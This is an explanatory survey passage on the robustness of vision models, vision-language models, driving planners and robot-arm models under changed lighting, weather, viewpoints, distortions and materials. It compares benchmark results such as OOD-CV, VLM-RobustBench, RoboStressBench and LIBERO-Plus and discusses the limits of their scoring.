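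*OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tripled the number of unusual photographs to 7,983 and added occlusion by pasting cut-outs of animals, plants and people over 40 to 60% of each object. The table shows how many points one standard network per task lost to each factor: ResNet-50 for classification, Faster R-CNN for detection and a ResNet-50 variant for pose estimation.

| Factor | Classification, 2021 | Classification, 2023 | Detection, 2021 | Detection, 2023 | Pose estimation |
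|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 12.0 | 15.2 | 11.0 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| Pose | 11.4 | 7.8 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 17.2 |
| Texture | 9.0 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| Background | 6.5 | 18.8 | 37.0 | 13.6 | 11.6 |
| Weather | 16.0 | 12.4 | 21.9 | 12.3 | 12.9 |
| Occlusion | – | 25.4 | – | 30.6 | 20.8 |
| *Score on ordinary pictures* | 85.2 | 83.9 | 72.6 | 40.6 | 62.4 |

The two detection columns use different scores. The 2021 paper counted a box as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5, and the much lower starting score in 2023 suggests a stricter threshold. An unusual background lowered the detector's score by about half in the first version and by a third in the second.

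In 2021, the weather hurt the classifier most, the background hurt the detector most, and the object's shape hurt the pose estimator most. Zhao and colleagues concluded that networks for different tasks rely on different visual cues. The set-up probably contributed too, because the classifier received pictures cropped to the object, with most of the background removed, while the detector had to search the whole scene. For a pose estimator, an unusual pose also changes the correct answer itself, to one that the training pictures did not contain.

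The larger collection changed the ranking for classification. Background went from the least harmful of the five original factors to the most harmful, and weather went from the most harmful to the fourth. Both versions used ResNet-50, so the new photographs are the most likely cause. Such a ranking depends on how unusual the collected examples are, and there is no common scale for comparing a strange background with a given amount of snow. The text of the 2023 paper still includes some older figures that contradict its own tables. Its pose-estimation results for the five original factors are the same as in 2021, so they probably do not reflect the new photographs.

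Two unusual factors together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. In the second version, an unusual pose lowered the classifier's score by 7.8 points and an unusual background by 18.8, but the combination lowered it by 40.4. Zhao and colleagues say this amplification occurs in all three tasks, but their figures for pose estimation support the claim less well. There, an unusual shape lowered the score by 18.9 points, unusual weather by 12.9, and both together by 32.6, which is barely more than the sum.

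These networks are small by current standards, and their task-specific training set had only 8,532 pictures. Replacing ResNet-50 with a small transformer, the design behind most current encoders, raised accuracy slightly on ordinary pictures but did not reduce the losses.

### Distortions that move pixels

Saxena and colleagues tested newer models on many more changes, all of them artificial. Their benchmark, VLM-RobustBench, has 49 distortions. 42 come at three strengths, and the other seven, such as mirroring the picture or removing its colour, are either on or off, which makes 133 conditions. The 11 open models, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, have 4 to 30 billion weights. The main results cover the nine that answer without writing out their reasoning first.

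The table gives average losses in points, or the range across the nine models, on MMBench and the more reasoning-based MMMU-Pro.

| Distortion | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold enlargement with interpolation | 26 to 34 | 6 to 13 |
| Strong elastic distortion | 23 to 29 | 4 to 14 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |
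| Conversion to grey | 3.2 | 0.4 |

By comparison, the strongest darkening lowered MMBench scores by only 1.6 points. It reduces each pixel to a tenth of its value, which corresponds to losing more than seven stops of light, but without the noise a real camera would add. An appendix table gives a larger drop for the Qwen models, about 4 points, but that is still less than their 7-point drop under mild glass blur. Heavy JPEG compression lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point.

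Glass blur imitates frosted glass by shuffling neighbouring pixels and smoothing the result. The InternVL models lost more accuracy at its mildest setting (9.8 points) than at its strongest (7.1 points). The settings differ in the amount of smoothing, and heavier smoothing may hide the shuffled pixels. If so, the mildest setting does more harm because it leaves the shuffling visible, even though it looks mild to a person.

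In 30% of model-distortion pairs on MMBench, at least one stronger setting of the distortion did less harm than a weaker one. Chance explains part of this, because the test is short and many of the losses are small. Even so, a tester can't assume that a system that passes at high severity will also pass at low severity.

At full strength, only three of the 42 distortions did more harm than turning the picture upside down: enlargement, elastic distortion and zoom blur (a smear outwards from the centre). Saxena and colleagues infer that the models are strongly biased towards things being the usual way up. But they kept the same questions and accepted answers for flipped pictures. If a question asks which of two people is on the left, a horizontal flip reverses the right answer, and a model that answers correctly for the flipped picture gets no credit. Flips also make printed words hard to read.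 The losses therefore include both real failures and correct answers marked wrong, in unknown proportions.

### "Semantically strong but spatially fragile"

Saxena and colleagues describe models that still recognise what a picture shows when its brightness or compression changes, but fail when its spatial structure changes. Resampling and geometric distortions caused about two thirds of the losses above 10 points on MMBench and all of those on MMMU-Pro.

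They suspect the vision encoder is the cause. Most VLMs use a vision transformer, which splits the picture into small square patches. Darkening changes the pixel values inside a patch but doesn't move the edges. Elastic distortion bends the edges and pushes some of them into neighbouring patches, so the encoder receives patches unlike those in its training data. Enlarging the picture by interpolation blurs sharp edges.

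Some results fit this explanation. Rotating a picture by up to 30 degrees moves everything in it but keeps neighbouring details together, and rotation was not among the five most harmful distortions for any model on MMBench. Other results fit less well. Colour inversion leaves every edge in place but still lowers scores by 10 points. Glass blur was also the ImageNet-C corruption on which ResNet-50 improved least over AlexNet, even though ResNet-50 does not divide its input into separate patches. Saxena and colleagues offer the patch explanation as a hypothesis, and testing it would require comparing otherwise similar models with different kinds of encoder.

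Enlargement is the hardest result to interpret. Making a picture six times as wide and six times as high should remove little information, but it produces 36 times as many pixels. VLMs differ in how they shrink or divide very large inputs, so some of the drop in performance may come from that step rather than from the encoder.

The model families also have different weaknesses. Under strong photon noise, Gemma lost 12.9 points and the InternVL models lost 12.4, but the Qwen models lost only 5.1 and the Molmo models 5.6. Model size made little difference to the worst case. Under enlargement, the Qwen model with 4 billion weights lost 26.3 points and the one with 30 billion lost 29.4.

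### How a reasoning test hides visual failure

The same models look much more robust on MMMU-Pro alone, where inverting the colours lowers accuracy by 1.4 points instead of 10.1 and swapping the colour channels doesn't lower it at all. This is because the pictures add only 11.9 points of accuracy on average in MMMU-Pro, compared with 46.7 in MMBench. A distortion that made every picture useless would therefore lower accuracy by about 12 points on MMMU-Pro and 47 on MMBench.

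Strong zoom blur, for example, lowers accuracy by a similar number of points on both tests, but it removes a quarter of the pictures' benefit on MMBench and more than three quarters on MMMU-Pro. Someone who looked only at the drop of about nine points on MMMU-Pro could miss that the models had almost stopped using the pictures.

Longer reasoning doesn't repair the damage. Saxena and colleagues also tested two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering. The larger one scored 50.0% on undamaged MMMU-Pro pictures, against 35.2% for the version that answers directly. Its worst loss, again from enlargement, was 23.1 points, compared with 9.0 for the direct version. This may be because it made better use of the pictures and so had more to lose. On MMBench, where both versions depend on the pictures, their worst losses were almost the same.

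### Stacked, shiny and badly lit objects

*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers difficulties that a robot could meet in a home or workshop, instead of artificial distortions. It sorts them into 16 "stressors" in four groups: material, viewpoint, lighting and geometry (the arrangement and form of the objects). Of the 7,183 examples, 2,927 come from existing collections and 1,660 are newly gathered photographs. For the other 2,596, image-editing models altered ordinary pictures, for example by adding clutter or glare, and annotators checked the results.

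The 16 models had to point at things, draw boxes around them, or answer multiple-choice questions about spatial relations, the state of objects and the next step of a plan. Qwen3.5-35B had the best overall score, 58.1%, compared with 46.2% for GPT-5.5 and 44.8% for Gemini 3.1. The table gives a harder and an easier stressor from each group.

| Group | Stressor | Qwen3.5-35B | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 |
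|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Misleading reflections | 45.3 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| Material | Object blends into background | 69.0 | 58.3 | 51.8 |
| Viewpoint | Extreme camera angle | 56.6 | 50.0 | 42.9 |
| Viewpoint | Object partly outside the frame | 73.2 | 62.8 | 57.5 |
| Lighting | Whole picture too dark | 55.3 | 41.8 | 44.3 |
| Lighting | Part of the picture too bright | 71.0 | 65.9 | 54.1 |
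| Geometry | Stacked objects | 27.1 | 21.8 | 27.3 |
| Geometry | Object partly hidden | 69.1 | 58.3 | 58.7 |

All three models did worst on stacked scenes. Partial occlusion was among the easiest stressors, although it did the most damage in OOD-CV. These findings are compatible because OOD-CV measures the drop in performance, while this table gives only the remaining accuracy. Each stressor in the table also has its own pictures and questions, so scores for stacked scenes could be low because those scenes come mostly with demanding location tasks, even if stacking added no visual difficulty.

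Different stressors harm different abilities. Wu and colleagues found that geometry usually did the most harm to pointing, box-drawing and spatial questions. This is probably because it is hard to see where one object ends and the next begins in, for example, a pile of similar boxes. Planning questions held up better under difficult geometry, but several models did worse on them when the material or viewpoint was difficult. Poor lighting made some models less accurate on the state of objects, such as whether a drawer is open.

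The scoring exaggerates some of the differences between models. A predicted box counts only if its IoU with the true box reaches 0.95. For an object 100 pixels wide, a box of the right size fails if it sits three pixels too far to one side. At the usual threshold of 0.5, GPT-5.5 placed 80.3% of its boxes correctly and Qwen3.5-35B placed 82.0%, but at 0.95 GPT-5.5 scored 15.0% and Qwen3.5-35B scored 32.1%. Nearly half of the examples involve finding a target, so this rule strongly affects the overall score. On spatial questions, which need no box, GPT-5.5 scored 80.3%, the highest of all 16 models.

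The scores also call for caution because the models could write at most 64 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have cut off some that reason before answering. Qwen3-VL-30B answered 99.8% of the planning questions correctly, while the 8-billion-weight version answered 64.2%. A gap that large suggests the questions contain a shortcut or resemble the larger model's training data.

The clearest evidence of damage comes from edited pictures that keep the question and the scene the same. On these pictures, the Qwen3-VL models fell from 51.0% to 35.5% on average, and the Qwen3.6 models fell from 64.3% to 40.1%. InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 barely changed, but they started at only 10 to 12%, so their stability is not evidence of robustness. Wu and colleagues do not split these losses by stressor, so we cannot tell from this comparison which stressor does the most damage.

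They also built StressDART, a small agent that tries to correct whatever makes an image hard to interpret. A Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters identifies the main stressor, and an image-editing model then brightens, enlarges or otherwise corrects the image. The Qwen3-VL model answers using both the original and the corrected version. Accuracy rose from 43.2% to 49.0%. Using the corrected image alone gave 48.9%, so keeping the original added only 0.1 percentage points on average, although it offers some protection when the editing model changes an important detail.

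Correcting the pictures improves the score, but the editing took about 150 hours of GPU time, three times as much as testing all the open models on the whole benchmark. The 8-billion-weight version of the same model scores 49.7% without any correction.

### Rendered objects

With computer graphics, a tester can change an object's material or viewpoint and leave everything else alone. The master's thesis *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset* (Leinberger, 2026) used a game engine to show 3D models of everyday objects from five sides. The objects appeared in materials such as wood, glass and camouflage, under coloured or dim light, against five backgrounds, and with or without fog. A second set of images showed them in plain plastic in nine colours.

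| Encoder | ImageNet | Varied factors | Plastic colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (L) | 81.1% | 38.6% | 30.9% |
| DINOv3 (L) | 83.3% | 38.3% | 36.6% |
| CLIP (L), adapted to ImageNet | 87.5% | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 77.5% | 9.2% | 8.6% |

Models, even the DINO encoders, often failed on views from directly above. Dim light did the least harm of the lighting conditions, which agrees with the small effect of noise-free darkening in VLM-RobustBench. Plain plastic was harder overall than the mixture of materials, backgrounds and light, probably because it removes the surface detail that helps separate similar classes.

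Some of the drop from ImageNet accuracy has other causes. On average, the vision models recognised 0.8% of the buses and 0.1% of the cabinets, which suggests that some 3D models matched ImageNet's labels poorly. When Leinberger accepted any answer within the right broad category, the best encoders' accuracy rose from about 38% to just over 50%, so many of their errors were confusions between related classes, such as two kinds of aircraft.

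A test can avoid such labelling problems if its correct answers come from the renderer's exact settings. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) describes two-object scenes in which only the shapes, colours, floor or light change. The cameras and the objects' positions stay fixed, so the correct viewing direction is the same in every version.

Material is also hard to judge when shape changes, as Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues found for the best of their models on rendered objects. In another of their tasks, two objects may differ in shape, lighting and material at once, and the model or person must say whether the material is the same. Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, was right 71.2% of the time and people 63.3%, so the best models do not trail people at every judgement of material. Qwen3.8-27B also tended to fail on the same comparisons as people, with a correlation of about 0.5 between difficulty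 for the model and difficulty for people.

### From test pictures to real scenes and larger models

Some artificial distortions have everyday counterparts. Digital zoom enlarges a distant figure by interpolation, and a camera on a ceiling or a drone may produce upside-down pictures. Strong elastic distortion is rarer, though wavy glass or moving water can cause something like it. An installer who knows that a camera hangs upside down can rotate its pictures before they reach the model, so a model that loses much of its accuracy on upside-down test images may still work well in use.

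Rendered scenes may predict performance on photographs better than corrupted images do. Leinberger ranked the same encoders on several tests. The rankings on the two rendered sets correlated at 0.83 and 0.94 with the ranking on ObjectNet's real photographs, but only at 0.65 and 0.49 with the ranking on ImageNet-C's corrupted images. Encoders can rank similarly on two tests and still lose different amounts of accuracy, so one that loses 40 points on renderings may lose more or less on real photographs.

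Larger models are more accurate on average but remain weak in the same areas. Qwen3.5's overall accuracy on RoboStressBench rose from 49.8% with 4 billion weights to 58.0% with 27 billion, but its accuracy on stacked objects rose only from 22.4% to 27.6%.

There is little evidence about the leading commercial models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 also had trouble with stacks and reflections, but the strict box rule lowers their scores, and Wu and colleagues give before-and-after results only for open models. Among the open models, the strongest family, Qwen3.6, lost the most, falling by 24 points, while Qwen3-VL fell by 15.5. Qwen3.6 led Qwen3-VL by 13 points on the original pictures and by less than five on the altered ones.

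## How do cars and robots perform when conditions change?

When a machine acts on camera images, a late detection can matter as much as a missed one. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, its software takes half a second to respond, and its brakes then slow it by 7 metres per second every second. The car covers 7 metres before braking and another 14 before stopping. If it detects a pedestrian 23 metres ahead, it stops about 2 metres short of them. If darkness delays detection until the pedestrian is 10.8 metres away, the car hits them at about 42 km/h.

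Many recognition errors do no harm. A robot that mistakes a mug for a cup can still pick it up. Other errors grow because each movement changes what the camera sees next. A gripper that lands slightly too far left produces an image unlike the training images, and the next movement may be worse. Tests of cars and robots therefore usually score the outcome, such as whether a planned path stays on the road or an object ends up in the right place. A failed attempt alone does not show whether the machine misread the scene or read it correctly and moved wrongly.

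### The same road in different weather

Footage of driving in rain often comes from different roads than footage of driving in sunshine, so a mistake in the rain may be due to a difficult junction rather than the weather. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, separated the two causes by using an image-generating model to repaint each of 2,304 real driving scenes in ten styles, including heavy rain, heavy snow, dusk, dust and motion blur. The road layout, the traffic and the correct path stayed the same.

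The tests covered three planners, networks that turn camera images into a path for the car to follow. LTF calculates one path directly, DiffusionDrive gradually refines rough candidate paths, and GTRS-Dense scores a large set of ready-made paths and picks the best. The test score is an average of criteria such as progress and comfort, multiplied by penalties for collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and ignoring traffic lights. A path that leaves the road therefore scores badly, however smooth it is.

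The table gives each planner's score on the original photographs and then on the repainted ones. The planners in the middle column had also trained on repainted scenes, but in five styles that the test did not include.

| Planner | Original version | Also trained on other styles | With frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 → 76.0 | 85.2 → 81.9 | 85.7 → 84.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 → 80.4 | 86.6 → 82.0 | 87.3 → 86.7 |
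| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 → 82.9 | 87.9 → 85.2 | 87.8 → 87.2 |

The original versions lost 6 to 10% of their scores. Wang and colleagues call this a catastrophic collapse, which is too strong for an average loss of that size. However, rare but serious errors can have little effect on an average. The planners failed in different ways. LTF lost 2.2 points to at-fault collisions on the original photographs and 5.3 on the repainted ones, and in one snowy scene its path ran into the kerb. GTRS-Dense mostly stayed on the road but made less progress, and in one example it planned to barely move. Stopping for no reason is usually less dangerous than leaving the road, but another car may hit the stopped car from behind.

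The planners in the last column use DINOv3, the encoder with the lowest error on corrupted images in the earlier comparison. Wang and colleagues froze its weights and trained only the layers that turn its features into a path. These planners lost 1% or less, without training on repainted scenes.

Freezing the encoder helped the planner handle changes in appearance. An LTF planner with a smaller DINOv3 encoder scored 86.4 on the original photographs whether or not the encoder was frozen. On the repainted photographs, it scored 84.5 with a frozen encoder and 79.9 with one that had been trained further. The extra training probably made the encoder's features more specific to the appearance of the training roads.

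Repainting a photograph is an imperfect substitute for bad weather. The image generator starts from a clear picture, so a car that real fog would hide may remain visible in the "dusty" version. The test also counts the same path as correct in sunshine and in heavy snow, although a careful driver would slow down in snow. The results are good evidence about unfamiliar colours and textures, but they provide little evidence about lost visibility or slippery roads.

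### Real weather and real crashes

ACDC and MUSES are collections of street scenes recorded in real bad weather and at night. ACDC has about 4,000 photographs taken in fog, rain or snow or at night, along with pictures of roughly the same places in ordinary conditions. MUSES covers similar conditions and adds recordings from other sensors. Both mainly test segmentation, so they measure whether a system can find the road and pedestrians but not whether a car would brake in time.

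Crashes show the consequences more directly, but their causes are harder to establish. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas with the driver-assistance system sold as Full Self-Driving, after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. These reports do not show how often the system fails in such conditions, or whether it fails more often than a human driver would.

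In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US organisation funded by insurers, used a larger sample, drawn from insurance data, to compare cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. Cars with the system had about a quarter fewer crashes with pedestrians overall, but there was no difference on dark roads without street lighting. The cars were 2017 to 2020 models, so newer systems may do better.

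A pedestrian's clothing can affect a car's performance, as lighting can. In night trials the institute published in 2025, two of the three cars tested usually hit a dummy wearing reflective strips, although these make pedestrians easier for human drivers to see.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with other sensors?

Carmakers disagree about whether cameras are enough. Tesla relies on cameras, while most robotaxi companies add other sensors, which measure different things:

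- Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. A pulse takes about a third of a microsecond to reach an object 50 metres away and come back. Lidar measures distance directly and supplies its own light, so it works at night, but fog, snow and spray scatter the pulses.
- Radar does the same with radio waves, which pass through fog and rain much better. It also measures how fast an object is approaching. Its picture is coarse, so a pedestrian beside a parked car can be hard to pick out.
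- Thermal cameras record the heat that people and animals give off. They need no lamp, but a person stands out less when the surroundings are about as warm as they are.

One argument for using only cameras in self-driving cars is that roads are designed for human sight. Every self-driving car needs cameras anyway to read lane markings, written signs and the colours of traffic lights. Cameras are also cheap and have high resolution, while each additional kind of sensor raises the cost and requires software to resolve disagreements between sensors. Supporters can also point out that people drive with little more than their eyes, so better software should eventually be enough. The results with frozen DINOv3 give this argument some support, because a better encoder removed most of the performance loss without any new sensor.

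The case for more sensors is that software cannot recover what the camera never recorded, such as detail lost to glare or a distant pedestrian lost in the noise of a dark picture. Different sensors also fail under different conditions. For example, if a camera missed 1 in 100 pedestrians at night, a radar missed 1 in 20, and their misses were unrelated, only 1 in 2,000 pedestrians would be missed by both. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because some obstacles, such as a van, would hide a pedestrian from both sensors.

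The planner tests cannot settle the dispute because the repainted pictures keep most of the information in the originals, and the extra sensors are most useful when that information is missing. The best evidence would come from testing systems on recordings of the same real scenes in fog and darkness, with and without each sensor. MUSES makes this comparison possible for segmentation.

### Changing one thing around a robot arm

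Researchers can vary conditions more systematically in simulated robot tasks. Many of these robots use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks, such as putting a named object into a basket. Current models complete 97 to 99% of them under ordinary conditions.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one kind of condition at a time in the same tasks. *DIVA* (2026), which tests a method for making VLA models ignore distractions, reports 10,030 variants: 1,599 with a different camera view, 1,550 with a different starting position of the arm, 1,142 with different lighting, 1,076 with different backgrounds, 1,601 with degraded images, 1,525 with added or moved objects and 1,537 with reworded instructions. Under the standard rules, a model trains only on ordinary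 LIBERO and attempts each variant once.

The table gives success rates in per cent for five models that followed these rules. OpenVLA-OFT, a model from 2025, is included for comparison, and its figures come from *PLaW-VLA* (2026). The other rows come from the papers that introduce or test each model: *PLaW-VLA*, *IronMan* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), *RoboSeed* (2026) for ABot-M0, and *Leap-VLA* (2026). The overall figure includes reworded instructions, and a dash marks an unavailable figure.

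| Model | Camera view | Arm's start | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Layout | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 69.6 |
| PLaW-VLA | 41.5 | 73.5 | 93.1 | 93.6 | 55.2 | 89.9 | 72.7 |
| IronMan | 64.4 | 75.9 | 93.4 | 64.4 | 78.3 | 83.7 | 79.1 |
| ABot-M0 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 | 94.1 | – | – | 80.0 |
| Leap-VLA | 77.2 | 68.4 | 53.5 | 55.6 | 82.6 | – | 69.2 |

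Most of these models handle new lighting well but do much worse when the camera or starting position changes. Leap-VLA shows the opposite pattern, with the best result for camera views and by far the worst for lighting. Its overall score is almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT's, so that score alone doesn't show how the two differ. Leap-VLA might be the better choice for a factory with fixed lamps and a camera that sometimes gets knocked, while OpenVLA-OFT might suit a room with large windows and a firmly mounted camera.

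*RoboSeed* notes that the categories are not equally difficult, so lower scores for camera views do not prove that camera view matters more than lighting in general.

*ΔWAM* (2026) also reports uneven results for a model of the same name, which scored 96.2% with a changed starting position but 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a changed layout. The reported overall score of 87.8% does not fit these figures, because with the official number of variants in each category it could not exceed about 83%, even if the model had succeeded on every noisy image.

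*CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent overall score, 94.6%, for a fairly small model with 2.4 billion weights. A score that high limits how weak the model can be in any category. Even if all its failures involved a moved camera, it would still have succeeded on about 66% of those variants, slightly more than ABot-M0 did. The model first trained on about 2.5 million robot episodes from public collections, none of them chosen to match the test.

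### Why light did so little damage

The good results under new lighting depend partly on where the cameras are. Many of these robots have one camera overlooking the table and another on the wrist. When Fei and colleagues blacked out both cameras for three models, success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the overview camera, the same models still succeeded on 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of tasks.

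The version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded on 85.8% of the tasks with changed lighting, compared with 68.2% for the version without one. The wrist camera sits close to the object, so a change in the room's light alters its view less. The gap was much larger when the overview camera was moved, at 59.7% against 16.8%. Moving the overview camera does not affect the wrist camera, which moves with the arm.

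A robot that succeeds because of its wrist camera may also still be bad at interpreting the overview image. It could then fail if something blocked the wrist camera or if the task required finding an object across the room.

### Several changes at once

RoboTwin is a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. According to *REKI* (2026), which tests its own method on RoboTwin, in the hardest test a model is trained on tidy scenes and then tested with the background, lighting, clutter and table height all changed together. Zhang and colleagues' IronMan completes 79.4% of the tasks in tidy scenes but 12.1% in this test. FastWAM, an earlier model, falls from 77.8% to 1.9%.

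The collapse depends heavily on the training scenes. Liang and colleagues' CogACT2 reaches 74.0% on the same test after task training in tidy scenes only, and 95.3% when that training also includes changed scenes. The second figure shows that a network can learn these tasks under varied conditions, but it doesn't measure performance in unfamiliar conditions, because the network has already trained on changed scenes.

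Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models*, tested some of the changes separately. Their main model was also FastWAM, which learns to predict both the robot's actions and the video that should follow from them. They changed its training only by covering parts of the camera images with cut-out objects and patterns half of the time. They kept the correct actions and future video the same, and pasted nothing over the test images. They then repeated the comparison on a real two-armed robot, with 1,500 trials across five tasks.

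| Test | Condition | Ordinary training | Partly covered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Same as in training | 74.9% | 80.2% |
| Simulation | New lighting | 65.9% | 77.5% |
| Simulation | Clutter | 18.6% | 62.5% |
| Simulation | New table and wall textures | 7.6% | 58.1% |
| Real robot | Same as in training | 80.7% | 86.0% |
| Real robot | Blue tabletop | 0.7% | 78.0% |
| Real robot | Brown tabletop | 1.3% | 65.3% |
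| Real robot | Low light | 10.0% | 72.7% |
| Real robot | Extra objects on the table | 49.3% | 56.0% |

After ordinary training, the real robot almost always failed when the table was a different colour. It succeeded once in 150 attempts on a blue table and twice on a brown one. The robot had learned each task from 50 demonstrations at the original table, and nothing in them showed that the table's colour was irrelevant. Covering parts of the images probably discouraged the network from relying on any single part, including the table.

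Simulation predicted some of the real results poorly. New lighting lowered the ordinary model's score by 9 points in simulation, but low light lowered it by about 71 points on the real robot. The two lighting changes may have differed in strength, and a real camera also adds noise or blur in dim light. The benefit for clutter was large in simulation but small on the real robot. On one of the five real tasks, extra objects lowered success from 20 to 17 out of 30 attempts.

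Each version of the model comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The gains of more than 60 points on the real robot are too large to plausibly be due to chance.

### Predicting regions instead of pixels

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next, often as video. A model that predicts video has to predict everything visible, including shadows, reflections and the pattern on a tablecloth. *Mask World Model* (Lou, Chi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes a robot's movements depend on irrelevant details. The paper's model instead learns to predict masks, simplified pictures that show only the regions occupied by the robot's arm and the relevant objects. It needs masks only during training and afterwards works from ordinary camera images.

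Lou and colleagues compared it with two other models on a real robot arm. The four tasks were putting bread and a hot dog into a basket, putting a pen into a drawer, pouring water into a bowl and placing a book on a shelf. Each model had 50 demonstrations per task and made 80 attempts under each condition, 20 per task.

| Model | Ordinary | New tablecloth | Brighter or dimmer light | New object colours | Average of the three changes |
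|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-ACT | 23.8% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| π0 | 38.8% | 13.8% | 17.5% | 26.3% | 19.2% |
| Mask World Model | 67.5% | 27.5% | 56.3% | 42.5% | 42.1% |

Mask World Model succeeded more than twice as often as GE-ACT or π0 after conditions changed, but much of that advantage existed before the changes. It kept 62% of its ordinary success rate, compared with 53% for GE-ACT and 49% for π0, a smaller difference than the average success rates suggest. The comparison is also uncertain because there were few trials. For example, GE-ACT fell from 19 successes to 15 when the lighting changed.

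Changing the background reduced success the most for all three models, although the tablecloth is irrelevant to pouring water. Even the model designed to ignore such details succeeded less than half as often. Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in real-robot trials, where IronMan averaged 91 points out of 100 under ordinary conditions and 57 with a new tabletop texture. FastWAM scored about 6 with the new texture. Some models scored high on background changes in LIBERO-Plus, but these results suggest that those scores may not carry over to real tables.

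### Changed colours and changed shapes

Changing an object's shape alters the physics of a task, unlike changing its colour. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) changed shapes and colours in PushT, a simple simulated task in which a round pusher slides a T-shaped block into a target position. The robot has a picture of the goal and a world model. In each round of planning, it tries 300 sequences of movements in the world model, keeps the 30 most promising and generates new ones similar to them. After 30 rounds, it carries out the plan whose predicted result looks most like the goal.

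"Looks most like" here means having the most similar features, not the most similar pixels. The researchers compared three world models. Two used features from frozen DINO encoders pretrained on large, varied image collections. One of these, DINO-WM, kept separate features for each image patch, and the other grouped them by object. The third, LeWM, learned its own encoder from recordings of the task.

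When the colours of the objects changed, the two models with frozen encoders kept most of their success, while LeWM's collapsed. This is probably because a DINO encoder has been trained on many objects in many colours, so it produces similar features for a red block and a grey one of the same shape. The part of the model that predicts movement then receives familiar input, and the planner still ranks the possible plans correctly. LeWM was trained only on a grey block against a white background, so nothing in its training taught it to ignore colour. The planners with frozen DINOv3 in Wang and colleagues' driving test were probably stable for the same reason.

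Frozen features have limits even when only the appearance changes. A new background colour was difficult for all three models, perhaps because it alters every part of the image.

All three models failed when an object's shape changed. Nazirjonov and colleagues attribute this to contact, because objects with different shapes move differently when pushed. A push near the end of the T's crossbar turns the block. A square block has no crossbar, so the same push may slide it sideways or miss it altogether. The world model has learned only how a T responds, so it could not predict how a square moves even with perfect information about the square's position.

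The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it. A new shape also changes the image features, so errors in those features could still cause part of the failure. Researchers could check by giving the predictor the exact outline and position of the new block. If the robot still failed, the problem would be in the prediction of movement.

In a second task, where a robot arm moves a cube, the models with frozen encoders stayed close to their usual success rates under all the changes. This task is easier to pass by luck, since random movements succeed 48% of the time. The changes included the cube's size and colour but not its shape.

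### Failures of seeing and failures of acting

The most direct test for a visual failure is to change the image while keeping the correct movement the same. Ding and colleagues stopped the simulation at 100 moments, replaced the table and wall textures without moving the robot or the objects, and measured how much the model's planned movements changed. Across 13 versions of the training method, the versions whose plans changed less tended to succeed more often with new backgrounds (r = −0.97). Failures with new backgrounds therefore seem to come largely from how the network processes the image.

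Changing the arm's starting position tests the robot's movement more than its vision, because the objects look much the same but the arm has to take a different route to them. OpenVLA-OFT did well with new backgrounds but badly with new starting positions, so recognising the objects was probably not its main problem when the starting position changed.

When the camera is moved, a robot has to recognise objects from an unfamiliar angle and also convert their positions in the image into movements. Suppose a cup appears on the left of the image. If the camera moves to the opposite side of the table, the cup appears on the right, but the arm still has to reach in the same direction. A model that has learned to link "left in the image" with "move the arm left" will now move the arm the wrong way, even if it recognises the cup.

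*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) expresses a model's movements in a local frame of reference that depends on what the robot observes, instead of in fixed room coordinates. Its largest improvements on LIBERO-Plus were for moved cameras and changed starting positions, where it reached 69.7% and 66.0%. Liang and colleagues express CogACT2's movements relative to the camera, and found that mixing in data with robot-based coordinates made the model worse. Both results suggest that moved cameras reduce performance partly because of how models link images to movements.

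Some robots see and move well enough but carry out the wrong task when the camera view changes. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one group of tasks filmed from the left and another filmed from the right. When they swapped the views, the model never completed the task it was given, and it often performed one from the group it had learned from that camera position. A version trained to separate the task from the viewpoint succeeded 58% of the time and rarely performed a task from the wrong group.

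Fei and colleagues found a similar problem with instructions. When they told the robots to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, with both in the scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to go for the soup anyway. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one, so its good scores with reworded instructions do not show that it understood them. The models also coped fairly well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target had moved, which suggests that they had partly memorised where to reach.

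## What makes a vision system more robust?

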